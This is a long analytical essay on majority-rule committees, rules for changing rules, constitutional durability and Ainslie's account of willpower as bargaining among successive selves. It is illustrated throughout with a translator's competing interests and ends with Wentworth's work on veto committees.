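Experiments suggest that committees are steadier than McKelvey's theorem implies, but also that they stray from outcomes that should be perfectly stable. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, Fiorina and Plott (1978) had groups of five choose a point on a plane and paid each member more for points closer to an assigned ideal. Members could propose changes one at a time until a majority voted to stop. When there was a core, it predicted the results better than any other theory they tested. When they moved one member's ideal slightly, there was no longer a core, but the choices still clustered near the centre. Results differed considerably when members had little money at stake.

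Some later experiments were less favourable to the core. *Experiments on the Core* (1981) reports that when members could talk freely, the core's success seemed to depend on details that should have been irrelevant, such as which other options could beat which. Committees in these experiments also made only one binding decision, so the results can't show whether the same people would choose differently next time. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) reports an experiment that repeated the decision, using two of Fiorina and Plott's sets of ideals. Committees that had a core drifted away from it over the rounds, and having one made no noticeable difference.

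In the winter of 2012–13, 240 people in Cologne took part in a larger experiment of this kind. They formed 12 five-person committees in each of four conditions. Each committee made 20 decisions, and its members could not talk to each other. In every round a computer picked a random member, who could keep the current point or propose a new one for a majority vote. Everyone could see what each point would pay everyone else.

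In the low-conflict condition, the committees without a core had the five ideals in the earlier table. For the committees with a core, A's ideal was instead at (39, 68), where the line between B's and D's ideals crosses the line between C's and E's, which meets Plott's condition for a core. In the high-conflict conditions, the ideals of B, C, D and E were much further apart. The table shows the spread of each committee's 20 choices around their average and how far the committees moved in a typical round, both in units on a 200 by 150 grid.

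| | Spread of choices | Average move per round |
|---|---|---|
| **Low conflict, core** | 11.7 | 6.0 |
| **Low conflict, no core** | 13.9 | 9.4 |
| **High conflict, core** | 40.7 | 24.9 |
| **High conflict, no core** | 44.3 | 27.5 |

Neither difference in spread between committees with and without a core was statistically significant. Under low conflict, committees with a core moved less from round to round, but that result was borderline (p = 0.055). With only twelve committees per condition, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Conflict had a much larger effect, roughly tripling the spread with or without a core.

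Some committees had a core, an outcome that no majority can gain by leaving. They chose it in only 14.6 per cent of decisions under low conflict and 22.9 per cent under high conflict. Eight of the 12 low-conflict committees reached the core at least once, but seven of those later left it, which is hard to explain if members vote only for their own earnings.

Fairness is one explanation. E's ideal was the furthest from the core, and committees tended to choose points slightly to E's side of the core. In a quarter of all decisions, proposers suggested a point that paid them less than the current one, though E seldom did this. Members were also more likely to accept a proposal if it raised the lowest payment in the group. They knew everyone's payments, so simple mistakes are unlikely to explain the pattern.

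A wish to finish a book includes no concern for the worst-off wish, but subagents could still behave like the committees if neglect makes a wish stronger. After three weeks without an evening off, the translator's desire for company may be strong enough to move her plans towards leisure, as the committees moved towards E. Her body protects her health to some extent in the same way. But a friendship she has neglected for a year may cross her mind less often, so this process would protect only the wishes that grow stronger with neglect.

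The experiment also suggests that rules of procedure may not explain all the stability of real committees. Its members could change both numbers at once, yet under low conflict their decisions still didn't move far. The procedure did limit them to one proposal each before the computer chose a proposer again, so nobody could plan a sequence like the one that led to the book fair. Proposers gained between 51 and 160 tokens on average from their turn, out of a possible 1,000 a round. Those who happened to get a second turn immediately afterwards gained only about 10 more.

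### Who sets the translator's agenda

In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) holds that voting always involves some control of the agenda. Predicting a result requires knowing what the agenda setter and the voters want, what the rules are, whether voters look ahead, and what each of them knows. In a legislature the setter is usually easy to identify, because a committee chair or party leader has the job. The translator has no such official, and her agenda depends on what comes to her attention, such as an email from her editor, a stiff back or a message from a friend.

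If these prompts arrive more or less at random, her agenda works like the one in Cologne, and no subagent can use it to rule the others. But if she is anxious about a deadline, every train of thought may lead back to it. The anxiety then proposes each plan in response to how she reacted to the last one, combines her hours, meals and friendships into a single package, and pushes her to decide before bed. Those are nearly the conditions under which Ali and colleagues' setter gets whatever it wants. Their setter also knows the voters' preferences and plans several moves ahead, while anxiety may do neither. In their example, though, always proposing the best available improvement is enough, and a persistent feeling might manage that.

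Such an agent would have a ruling goal in practice. A majority of her subagents would support each change of plan, but her final plans would follow the ranking of the part that controls her attention. An observer who looked only at the votes would miss this, and she might too, because she would remember agreeing to every step.

She can make it harder by taking up one issue at a time, or by writing down the options on Friday and not considering new ones on Saturday morning. A fixed list would have kept her from the book fair, but it would have led her to a day at her desk instead of in the hills. She could also rotate the right to propose, so that the first suggestion for Saturday comes from work one week, health the next and leisure the week after. The rota would also need protection, because the people who live under such rules also choose them, as the political scientist William Riker objected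 to Shepsle. *Majority Rule Outcomes and the Choice of Germaneness Rules* (Humes 1993) shows that this choice can be as unstable as the decisions the rules are supposed to settle.

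## Whether the rules survive attempts to change them

The translator's rota for suggesting Saturday plans lasts only while her subagents go along with it. When its turn comes, the work subagent might propose making the first suggestion every week until the book is done. If the leisure subagent agrees in exchange for a free Friday, the rota ends without either of them breaking a rule.

*Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (Riker, 1980) makes the general objection, describing institutions as "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants". People who can foresee where each rule leads will prefer the rules that produce outcomes they like. Those who keep losing under a rule therefore have a reason to attack it, and if a majority can replace the rule, majorities may cycle among rules just as they cycle among plans. *Losers in Politics (and How They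 Sometimes Become Winners)* (Shepsle, 2003) finds in Riker's work the idea that politicians out of power give political life its rhythm, because they are always looking for ways to change their fortunes.

A single member can overturn a rule if the others need him. Shepsle (2005), in *Rational Choice Institutionalism*, recalls childhood baseball games beside a creek. The rule was that a runner could advance one base when the ball rolled into the water. But the boy who owned the bat and ball might insist that it counted as a home run, and the others would give in because he could take his things home. The translator's health subagent is in a similar position, because the translator can't work or go out if she is ill.

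### Why losers often leave the rules alone

Many rules still last for decades. McKelvey's theorem assumes that proposers lose nothing by making a proposal, but those who attack the rules may provoke retaliation from whoever benefits from them. Many bodies require more than a bare majority to change their procedures. Rules can also persist because, as Hardin argued, nobody gains by switching to a new convention alone. *Constitutional Stability* holds that this view better explains how constitutions enforce themselves and strengthens Riker's case for devices such as the separation of powers.

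Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, adds that people choose rules without knowing which disputes will come up. A senator who would like to end a filibuster today may want to mount one next year. Uncertainty can even block a change that would benefit most members, as Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in 1991. Suppose that under a new rule, three members of a five-member committee would each gain 2 and the other two would each lose 2. Two of the winners already know they will gain. The other three members know only that one of them will gain, so each has a one in three chance of gaining 2 and a two in three chance of losing 2, an expected loss of about 0.67. All three vote against the rule, and it fails by three to two.

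This protection is weaker inside one mind. A senator's party may be in the majority one year and the minority the next, but the translator's work subagent will want more hours at the desk next year too, so it can tell fairly well which rules favour it. It still can't foresee whether she will have a deadline, a cold or a visitor in a given week.

Uncertainty also does little to stop people from breaking a rule. In *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, Muthoo and Shepsle (2017) describe a sequence in which members design a rule, learn what situation they are in, and then follow, revise or break the rule. Unlike a revision, which will apply to every later dispute, a breach settles only the present one, and by then everyone knows who will gain.

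In January 1890, for example, Democrats in the US House of Representatives were demanding roll calls and then staying silent when the clerk read their names, so that the House seemed to have too few members present to do business. The Speaker, Thomas Reed, told the clerk to count the silent members as present, although no rule allowed this. The Republican majority supported him, and about two weeks later the House wrote his method into its rules.

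Muthoo and Shepsle define an institution as a "pruning" of a larger game that includes everything the players could physically do. The rules cut off some of the game's branches. Reed could still take one of those branches because the rules only forbade it, whereas Ulysses' ropes removed the option. An agent's rules for its own deliberation are usually more like the rules Reed faced.

### Rules that would vote for themselves

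In a 2004 paper, *Choosing How to Choose*, the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson asked which voting rules would survive a vote held under those same rules. They call a rule self-stable if no rival can win the number of votes that the rule itself requires for a change.

An example with invented numbers shows how every rule can fail this test. Suppose the translator settles a plan on Sunday and gives five of her interests a vote on any later change. Work, leisure and her wish to be admired each favor a proposed change half the time, health a third of the time, and her fear of the deadline a fifth of the time. Each interest favors or opposes a change independently of the others and cares only about how often it gets its way. The translator must decide how many votes a change should require.

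The two-vote and three-vote rules give different results only when exactly two interests want the change. Work is one of those two on 18.3 per cent of occasions and one of the three opponents on 17.5 per cent, so it slightly prefers the two-vote rule, and so do leisure and the wish to be admired. Health is one of the two on only 10.8 per cent of occasions and one of the three opponents on 25 per cent, so it prefers the three-vote rule, as does her fear of the deadline. The same method gives the other comparisons.

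| Votes needed now | Rival that can replace the rule | Votes for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 5 |
| **2** | 3 | 2 |
| **3** | 2 | 3 |
| **4** | 3 | 4 |
| **5** | 4 | 5 |

Every rule loses to some rival. If she starts by requiring all five votes, her interests can reduce the number to four, then to three, then to two. Two votes are then enough to put it back up to three, and the rule can alternate between two and three for ever. (With only work, health and leisure voting, requiring two votes out of three would always be self-stable in this model.)

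The alternation stops if she keeps one threshold for changing plans and a higher one for changing the rule. If changing the rule takes four votes, neither the three interests that prefer the two-vote rule nor the two that prefer the three-vote rule can change it. Barberà and Jackson proved that there is always a self-stable combination of an ordinary threshold and an amendment threshold, and that the amendment threshold is higher in most, but not all, such combinations.

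But the higher threshold protects whichever of the two rules she starts with. Whenever the rules give different results, two interests want the change and three oppose it, so the three-vote rule satisfies more of them. If she starts with the two-vote rule, requiring four votes to amend it will preserve the worse rule.

*Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* applies a stricter test, calling a rule inconsistent if it rejects itself when people use it to choose among rules. Semih Koray, who introduced the idea, proved in 2000 that only a dictatorship can treat all options alike, respect unanimous choices and choose itself against every possible set of rivals. Barberà and Jackson avoid this result by considering only rules that differ in the number of votes they require. An agent that wants stable rules without letting one goal dictate its choices therefore has reason to limit which rival rules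 its parts may propose.

### Refusing an improvement

Members may also oppose a better rule because of what it would lead to. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed this in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). In their leading example, an elite governs an absolute monarchy and could allow a constitutional one. Both the elite and the middle class would prefer that, but it would give the middle class enough power to introduce full democracy, which the middle class likes best and the elite likes least.

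Suppose the elite gets 4 a year under absolute monarchy, 6 under constitutional monarchy and 1 under democracy, while the middle class gets 1, 4 and 6. If the elite allows the reform, it gets 6 for one year and 1 in every later year. Refusing is better if

4 / (1 − δ) > 6 + δ / (1 − δ), which means δ > 2/5.

A patient elite refuses the arrangement that both sides prefer to absolute monarchy because it wouldn't last, so absolute monarchy survives. Patience let the translator's subagents keep their agreement, but here it prevents the parties from making one.

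A translator's work subagent might refuse to give leisure control of Friday, even if the translator would get more done when rested, because leisure could then join health in claiming Thursday. A rule barring leisure from controlling other days without work's consent would remove this danger, provided leisure couldn't later repeal it. Work could then accept the free Friday, so making a rule hard to change can allow reforms as well as prevent them.

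### Can an amendment clause amend itself?

If a four-vote requirement protects the translator's voting rule, something must also protect the four-vote requirement. She could apply it to itself, so that lowering it to three takes four votes. The philosopher Peter Suber examined this arrangement in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990). Law introduces the puzzle with the old question of whether God can make a stone too heavy for God to lift, then quotes Suber's legal version. If a ruler can make any law, he can make one that limits his own power, and he then can't repeal it. If he can't make such a law, his power is already limited.

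The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited power. A ruler with "continuing" omnipotence can do anything except permanently reduce his own power. A ruler with "self-embracing" omnipotence can do even that, but is then no longer omnipotent. Both ideas are consistent, so a legal system has to settle which applies. Law explains that British courts have treated Parliament's power as continuing, although Parliament could arguably bind itself to a more demanding procedure. For example, a statute might require any later repeal to be stated unmistakably.

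The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued that an amendment clause can't validly replace itself with a conflicting one, since the new clause would get its authority from a clause it contradicts. Suber replied that legal validity depends on what people accept in practice, and that people do accept self-amendment.

The US Senate's Rule V keeps the chamber's rules in force from one Congress to the next unless senators change them as the rules provide. Under Rule XXII, ending debate on a change to the rules takes two-thirds of the senators voting, even when the proposed change would lower that requirement.

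In 1975 a group of senators wanted to make it easier to end debates. As Shepsle recounts, one of them, James Pearson, moved that the Senate immediately stop debating the change, relying on its constitutional power to determine its own rules. The majority leader objected that Rule V forbade this. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, who was presiding, said he would follow Pearson's procedure if the Senate set the objection aside. Senator James Allen asked how the Senate could follow a procedure laid down in a motion it hadn't yet adopted. A majority backed Rockefeller anyway. The senators eventually compromised on a lower threshold for ordinary business but kept the two-thirds threshold for rule changes. In 2013 a majority again reinterpreted the rule, without changing its text, so that a bare majority could end debate on most nominations.

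Shepsle concludes that a self-governing group can't commit itself to its rules. The Senate's two-thirds requirement still had some effect, since most attempts to change the filibuster rule between 1917 and 1975 failed. But it worked because enough senators valued the rule or feared the precedent, so the same clause in an agent would work only to the extent that the agent's parts were willing to defend it.

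### What happens to national constitutions

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated that half of national constitutions are replaced within nineteen years, based on data they collected on those written since 1789. Thomas Jefferson had proposed in 1789 that every constitution should expire after nineteen years, so that no generation could bind the next. Elkins and colleagues also found that constitutions tended to last longer if they were easier to amend, if more groups had taken part in writing them, and if they were more detailed. The first of these findings suggests that people may replace a constitution if they can't amend it.

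These are correlations, and a country whose citizens already get along may find it easy to both write and keep an inclusive constitution. How long a constitution lasts is also a poor measure of whether the government obeys it. The Soviet constitution of 1936 lasted forty-one years, though the government did not honor its promise of freedom of speech.

In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg studied more directly whether governments obey their constitutions. For six political rights, they compared what constitutions had promised since 1946 with how governments treated people. Governments that want to respect a right may be more likely to write it down, so Chilton and Versteeg used each country's other constitutional choices to estimate how likely it was to adopt the right, and compared countries with similar estimates. They found better treatment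 where constitutions included rights exercised through organisations, such as the right to form unions or political parties, but not where they included individual rights, such as freedom from torture.

Their explanation is that a union or party has both a motive to defend the right that protects it and the means to do so. Strong unions might instead win both the constitutional clause and good treatment, without the clause causing the treatment, and matching countries on their constitutions wouldn't fully rule that out. But the explanation fits the Senate's history and Madison's view that a written boundary needs somebody with a motive to guard it.

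For the translator, "don't neglect your friends" is like an individual right, because work can violate it on any evening without anyone complaining. A standing dinner every Thursday is more like a right to organise, because four other people will ring her if she doesn't come.

### An agent that can rewrite its own rules

A person can't decide to stop getting tired or to forget a habit. An agent that could edit its decision procedure directly would have fewer such obstacles to changing itself, and whichever part did the editing could undo any agreement among the others. Its parts would want the rules to be hard to change, because otherwise they would have little reason to make concessions, just as Chinese farmers had little reason to invest in land that the leadership could take back.

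Yet the parts write the rules before they know what the agent will need. Law calls the corresponding danger for governments "overcommitment": a government may restrict itself permanently, and more than it needs to for its promises to be believed. Suppose the translator adopts "no work after six" and requires all three subagents to agree to any change. Two years later she could interpret at evening events, which she would enjoy and which pay well. Leisure still gains from the old rule, so it blocks the change. If the rule now leaves her worse off by 4 a week on balance, she will keep losing that much for as long as leisure refuses to change it.

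A waiting period limits that loss. If two subagents can change the rule but the change takes effect only after four weeks, she loses 16 in all from the outdated rule. The delay also stops the work subagent from suspending the rule at six on Tuesday to finish a page. It restores some of the uncertainty that protects legislatures' rules, because the work subagent can't be sure what kind of week the new rule will first apply to. Sweden has a stronger version: parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between.

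A delay offers less protection when the imbalance is lasting. If work and leisure both gain from abolishing her bedtime, they will still want to abolish it in four weeks. A veto for health would protect the bedtime, but health could then keep it at ten o'clock long after she had stopped needing so much sleep.

She could also borrow Jefferson's idea and let each rule expire after a year unless two subagents renew it, so that an outdated rule would need active support to survive. But the effect would depend on what happened if they failed to agree. If her evenings had no rules until they did, the work subagent could hold out for longer hours, just as Romer and Rosenthal's school superintendent could get a larger budget when the alternative was no school.

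## Personal rules as agreements among successive selves

No court enforces a person's decision to stop work at six, and she can repeal it whenever she likes, yet many people keep such rules. The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains this as a bargain among successive selves, meaning the same person at different times. Each self wants the others to show restraint but wants an exception for itself. In *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) imagine a Hobbesian state of nature inside one person, where long-range plans seldom survive because something more tempting turns up before she can finish them. They propose a way out that doesn't require a sovereign.

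### Why plans come undone

In a repeated game, the discount factor takes the same proportion off a benefit's value for each round of delay. But experiments suggest that people and other animals discount differently, as Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, explains. Their valuations fit a hyperbolic curve better:

value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

Here k measures impatience. Suppose the translator's k is 1 per day. Staying at her desk this evening is worth 50 to her now. Going for a run is worth 95, but she won't feel the benefit until tomorrow, so its value now is 95/2, or 47.5, and she stays at her desk. Ten days earlier, the desk was worth 50/11, or 4.5, and the run 95/12, or 7.9, so she planned to run. Her preference switches about two hours and forty minutes before she has to choose, although she has learned nothing new about either option.

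Someone who halved the value of every benefit for each day of delay would also choose the desk tonight, but she would have made the same choice ten days ago. Although very impatient, she would never break a plan merely because the time had come to carry it out.

Ainslie often asks audiences to choose between a cheque for $100 that they can cash now and one for $200 that they can't cash for three years. More than half usually take the $100, according to Scott-Kakures's review of Ainslie's 2001 book *Breakdown of Will*. When Ainslie offers $100 in six years or $200 in nine, almost everyone picks the $200.

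Many economists prefer a simpler formula from David Laibson, which gives immediate rewards extra weight and discounts later ones at a steady rate. It also predicts that people will break their plans. Some of its supporters attribute the extra weight to cravings and strong emotions. Ainslie objects that people also put off boring tasks and fail to pay into pensions when they feel no craving or strong emotion.

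### Choosing a series at once

Suppose the translator will face the same choice again in five days. The table shows what each combination is worth to her this evening.

| This evening | In five days | Value now |
|---|---|---|
| **Desk** | Run | 63.6 |
| **Run** | Run | 61.1 |
| **Desk** | Desk | 58.3 |
| **Run** | Desk | 55.8 |

If she had to make one decision for both evenings, she would run, because two runs are worth 61.1 and two evenings at the desk 58.3. She values the desk more than the run only when the evening is very close. Five days away, the run is already worth 13.6 to the desk's 8.3, a difference that outweighs the 2.5 she gives up by running tonight. Under steady discounting, a second pair of options would raise both totals by the same proportion, so considering them together wouldn't change her choice. The series of runs can also be worth more under Laibson's formula, if its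 steady discount rate is low enough. Ainslie objects that the formula assumes the patience that a theory of self-control ought to explain.

But she doesn't have to make one decision for both evenings. She would most like to work tonight and run next time, and the four values are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. Working tonight is worth 2.5 more than running, whatever she does in five days. When the next evening comes, she can reason the same way. A resolution to choose in series doesn't remove the familiar thought "just this once".

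According to Ainslie, people use their present behaviour to predict their future behaviour. *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure* (Ainslie, 2009) gives the example of a dieter with a piece of chocolate. Eating it won't make a detectable difference to her weight, but she may stop expecting to stick to her diet, and then she has less reason to refuse the next piece.

To the translator, a run in five days is now worth 5.2 more than an evening at the desk that day. She therefore does better to run tonight if doing so raises the chance of that run by at least 48 percentage points. If four later evenings at five-day intervals all depend on tonight's choice, a rise of about 19 points in the chance of running on each is enough. A personal rule such as "I run on Tuesdays and Thursdays" works by making many later evenings depend on this one.

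Ainslie and Monterosso isolate the effect with a thought experiment. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does today, so she may as well have a cigarette now. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, she may also as well have one, since it will do her little harm. She has a reason to refuse only if she doesn't know what she will do later and thinks that today's choice bears on it.

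### What replaces retaliation

Two people in a prisoner's dilemma can hurt each other, but the translator's next self has no way to hurt tonight's self, who will be gone by then, and no reason to want to. Tonight's self cares what later selves will do, but they can't change what has already happened to her.

According to Ainslie, a loss of confidence takes the place of retaliation. A self who expects her successors to run has a reason to run herself, because skipping would make their runs less likely. If she expects them to stay at their desks, she stays at hers, because her run would be wasted. The earlier self who started the decline has reason to fear this even though nobody means to punish her, because she wanted those later runs. Ainslie compares this with governments that avoid using even one nuclear weapon for fear that nuclear war will become normal.

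This works better than punishment in one respect, because a self who has lost confidence gives up nothing by following her strongest inclination, whereas each guard in Hurwicz's circle had to give something up to penalise another and might have preferred to do nothing. But the loss falls on later selves who did nothing wrong, so it deters tonight's self only as far as she cares about them. As in other repeated games, the deterrent disappears if the selves know which occasion is the last.

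The philosopher Michael Bratman raised a deeper objection, which Scott-Kakures repeats. The translator's run on Tuesday is evidence that she will run on Thursday, but it doesn't seem to be a reason to do so. When she decides, she is supposed to be asking what to do, not predicting what she will do. A defender of Ainslie can reply that the prediction affects what running on Thursday would achieve, because if she expects to keep running, Thursday's run protects a series of later ones. This makes Tuesday's run relevant, but only if Thursday's self really is unsure what she will do and can't simply decide to trust herself again.

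That last condition is hard to meet. Suppose she worked late on Tuesday. By Wednesday she again prefers a future of regular runs, so she could declare that Tuesday didn't count and start again. But if Tuesday's self could foresee this, she had no reason to fear a lapse. Two people in a repeated game have a similar problem, since both may gain by forgiving a breach and resuming their agreement.

### Confidence and memory

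The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, deal with this by treating a lapse as evidence about a person's will. In their model, a person doesn't know how strong her will is. She finds out when temptation is at its worst, but afterwards she can't recall how strong the temptation felt. She can remember what she did, so she judges her will by her behaviour, as an observer would.

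The following numbers are invented but satisfy the model's conditions. On Tuesday and again on Thursday, the translator first decides whether to set out for a run. Staying in is worth 4 but feels like 8 because it is immediately pleasant. If she sets out, she can turn back halfway, which is worth 6, or finish, which is worth 15 minus 4 for the discomfort. At the halfway point, the discomfort feels like 8 if she has a strong will and 10 if she has a weak one. Finishing is worth 9 more than turning back before discomfort is counted, so with no later run to consider, she would finish if her will were strong and turn back if it were weak.

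On Thursday, the last day in the example, she sets out only if she thinks there is at least a 40 per cent chance that her will is strong:

0.4 × 11 + 0.6 × 6 = 8.

Suppose she starts the week with at least that much confidence but has a weak will. If she turns back on Tuesday and remembers it on Thursday, she will know that she is weak and stay in, getting 4 instead of the 6 she would get from half a run. Turning back therefore risks losing 2, while finishing feels only 1 worse than turning back. She finishes if she is sure to remember a lapse, but turns back if she would forget it six times out of ten, because the expected loss is then only 0.8.

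A person who breaks her rule on Tuesday can't start afresh on Wednesday, because she can't decide to forget what Tuesday revealed about her. Her confidence and her memory both support the rule. But if her confidence is very low at first, she never tries, so she never learns that she might have succeeded.

The model also explains why people keep records of their own behaviour. Bénabou and Tirole extend it to include a journal, in which an honest entry takes a little effort and a convincing lie takes more. The person records her successes but leaves the page blank after a lapse, because a confession would gain her nothing and a lie isn't worth the effort. Her later self can then infer the lapse from the blank page. A journal can therefore increase self-control even though nobody else reads it and she is free to stop writing.

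Outside controls can weaken this process. If a friend dragged the translator round the whole course on Tuesday, she would learn nothing about her will, and if she were only moderately confident in it, she might not set out on Thursday. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why children of very strict parents may grow up with less self-control. This can't always happen, though, since the Philippine smokers who had been offered a deposit contract were still more likely to pass a test six months after the contract ended.

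Ainslie accepts most of this model's results but considers its assumption about memory a roundabout way to reach them. He thinks people can be unsure what they will do even without a fixed trait to discover, because each prediction changes the motives it was based on. The dieter guesses that she will resist, which gives her more to lose by eating. Then she notices a possible excuse, becomes less sure that she will resist, and so has less to lose. A small change in how she sees the choice can reverse her decision. This account fits the experience of wavering but is hard to test, because two people with the same incentives may behave in opposite ways.

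### Experiments on bundled choices

In 2001 the psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello looked for students who preferred a smaller sum of money today to a larger one in six days, but preferred the larger sum when both were delayed by another ten days. They then told these students that they would face the same choice five times, ten days apart. Bénabou and Tirole report that 33 per cent switched to waiting for the larger sum, although they could still choose differently each time. When the experimenters added that a student's first choice was the best indication of the later ones, 46 per cent switched. When students had to make one choice for all five occasions, 84 per cent switched.

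The 84 per cent is good evidence that people are more patient about a series than about a single choice, but not that they can bind themselves, because the experimenters had taken away the later choices. The 46 per cent comes closest to showing the effect of a personal rule, but with so few students, its difference from the 33 per cent was not statistically significant. Some of the 33 per cent might have changed their answers anyway, since the two sums were probably close in value to them.

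Kirby and Guastello found the same general pattern when they offered slices of pizza, and this time the suggestion had a significant effect. Another team, which included Ainslie, later repeated the money experiment with smokers and non-smokers. The suggestion made the smokers more patient but not the non-smokers, who may have had less room to improve. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a 2019 systematic review, counted four bundling experiments with people, three of which had positive results.

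Rats are also more patient when they choose for several trials at once. Ainslie and Monterosso gave eight rats a choice between some sugar water immediately and a larger amount after three seconds. All eight were more willing to wait when one choice fixed what they would get on three consecutive trials. A rat presumably has no views about its own character, so the effect of combining rewards doesn't depend on culture or self-image. For the same reason, the experiment can't show that people combine rewards by treating one choice as a precedent.

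In the earlier experiments with people, a series of payments also added up to more money than a single payment, and people are generally more patient about larger sums. In *Choice bundling, unpacked*, Stein and Madden (2021) kept the totals the same to remove this complication. They asked 252 people online to choose between a hypothetical $500 starting now and $1,000 starting later, paid in one, three or nine instalments. With a single payment, the average person would wait about 266 days for the larger sum. The wait before the first payment and between payments rose to 443 days with three instalments and 715 with nine.

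The hyperbolic formula predicted these averages fairly well from each person's answer about the single payment. But individuals varied so much that Stein and Madden could not conclude that the predictions and results were equivalent. Some delays were also unrealistic, since the longest would have put the ninth payment more than two hundred years away.

Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains in Cigarette Smokers*, extended the method to losses. Among 302 smokers, bundling increased the weight people gave to delayed gains, and increased the weight they gave to delayed losses even more. The researchers suggest that a smoker who feels an urge might do better to think of years of poor breathing than of years of good health. The money was again hypothetical, and they did not test whether anyone smoked less.

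These experiments support the arithmetic of bundling better than they support the claim that a lapse serves as a precedent. Some of the evidence for precedents comes from everyday life. Ainslie cites a study of Orthodox Jewish smokers who smoke on other days but never on the Sabbath, and who say that abstaining then takes little effort. This fits the view that willpower depends on confidence in a rule, since a rule that nobody expects to break should be easy to keep. If willpower were like a muscle, a whole day without cigarettes should tire it. But living in a community that keeps the same rule surely helps too.

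### Does this do without a ruling goal?

Ainslie's theory has no internal enforcer, but it does require a common scale. He and Monterosso hold that all of a person's options compete for the same reward in a single internal market, and that choice would otherwise be impossible. The translator therefore has one ranking of her options at any moment, but she has no ruling goal over time because the ranking changes as rewards come closer.

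The claim that choice requires a common scale is too strong. Wentworth's committee, which needs unanimity to make a change, has no such scale and can still choose, keeping what it has when its members disagree. Bargaining between subagents may not need one either. If a person's work and health subagents took turns controlling her evenings, each could treat the last few evenings as evidence of whether the other would keep the plan.

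The theory also casts doubt on Elster's view that one far-sighted part of a divided person governs the rest. Ainslie points out that the same interest can be far-sighted in one conflict and short-sighted in another, so it is not the planner by nature. Someone who wants good relations with his colleagues may have to restrain his wish for revenge on one of them. But the wish for revenge is the far-sighted interest when, to carry it out, he must restrain his urge to lash out too early or to panic halfway through.

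### Excuses and compulsions

If a rule depends on what counts as a lapse, the easiest way to break it is to argue that this occasion doesn't count. The translator may tell herself that a page she has nearly finished isn't really work, or that a week with a deadline is an exception. A rare exception, such as New Year's Eve, does little damage because it predicts little about ordinary evenings, but it can lead her to make exceptions for birthdays and then for Saturdays.

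Successive selves therefore need a clear way to tell when a rule has been broken, as citizens do when they face a ruler. Ainslie thinks this is why total abstinence is easier to maintain than moderation. He reports that most smokers eventually quit for good, as do about half of alcoholics, while only about five per cent of overweight dieters keep the weight off. A smoker can draw the line at no cigarettes, but a dieter has to eat something. The comparison is suggestive at best, since people who lose weight also get hungrier.

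Someone who can't find an excuse may avoid noticing the lapse. If the translator never adds up her late evenings, she can go on believing that she stops at six most of the time, and the belief still gives her some reason to stop. Ainslie explains some self-deception this way. Alternatively, after several failures she may decide that she can't stop on time in the last month of a book. This protects her confidence about the other eleven months, but she no longer tries in that one. Bénabou and Tirole use Ainslie's term for areas where someone has given up on a rule, "lapse districts", which he modelled on the districts where some cities tolerate vice.

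Rules can also become too strict. Suppose the translator has a cold on Thursday, and running would leave her worse off by 3. If she would later take a missed run as proof of a weak will and give up running altogether, leaving her worse off by 5, she will run despite the cold. If she would accept the cold as an excuse, she can stay in bed and run again on Tuesday. Bénabou and Tirole show that when people can tell real excuses from false ones, both ways of judging a missed run can be self-sustaining in someone with enough confidence in her will. For someone with less confidence, only the strict way may be. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain misers, workaholics and some people with anorexia, who keep proving their self-control even though doing so harms them far more than it helps.

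When people can't tell real excuses from false ones, the model predicts that those with weak wills will give in more often, because an excuse is always available, while those with strong wills will become more rigid, because they no longer trust even a good excuse. A person caught in a compulsive rule might then be better off if she could forget her lapses entirely, although in the simpler case the translator reached the end of her run because she had a good memory.

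## Committees with vetoes and the pull towards a single goal

*Why Subagents?*, an essay by the AI researcher John Wentworth, is the source of the committee that can choose without a common scale because every member has a veto. Four years later he changed his mind and argued that the members would do better to trade some of their vetoes away, and that the committee would have a single goal once they finished. If so, an agent that starts with checks and balances will tend to end up with a ruling goal, by agreement among its parts.

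### A committee that keeps what it has

In the first essay, one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and doesn't care about mushrooms, while the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. If they have plain cheese, both will accept either topping. Once they have one topping, the member who wants it vetoes a swap for the other.

The committee's preferences are incomplete, like Kay's between the beach holiday and the painting course. It keeps whichever topping it has, so its final pizza depends on where it started, whereas an agent that found the toppings equally good would be willing to swap back and forth. The committee accepts a change only if no member is worse off, so no series of changes can return it to its original pizza with less money.

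Wentworth shows that a committee like this, if it has enough members, can represent any preferences among a finite number of options that contain no cycles. He suggests only as a hypothesis that people contain such committees, and his result is weak evidence for it, because majority rule can also reproduce any pattern of choices if an observer may invent enough voters. His main real example is a financial market, whose traders accept only deals that leave none of them worse off. What the market will buy depends on how wealth is already spread among the traders, who never agree to redistribute it.

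The essay leaves out uncertainty, which Wentworth called a wide-open problem. Economists already had part of the answer in a 2004 result, which *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) describes. If people rank gambles with known probabilities, and their preferences satisfy every axiom of expected utility except possibly completeness, they choose as a unanimous committee would, with each member maximising its own expected utility.

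### Trading away two vetoes

Wentworth's colleague Nate Soares persuaded him that avoiding losses isn't enough. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker argues that competition weeds out systems that others can drain of resources, but not systems whose preferences depend on their past. The other replies that systems with such preferences pass up gains.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) illustrate this reply with an example in which they share a pizza and accept a swap only if both prefer the new pizza.

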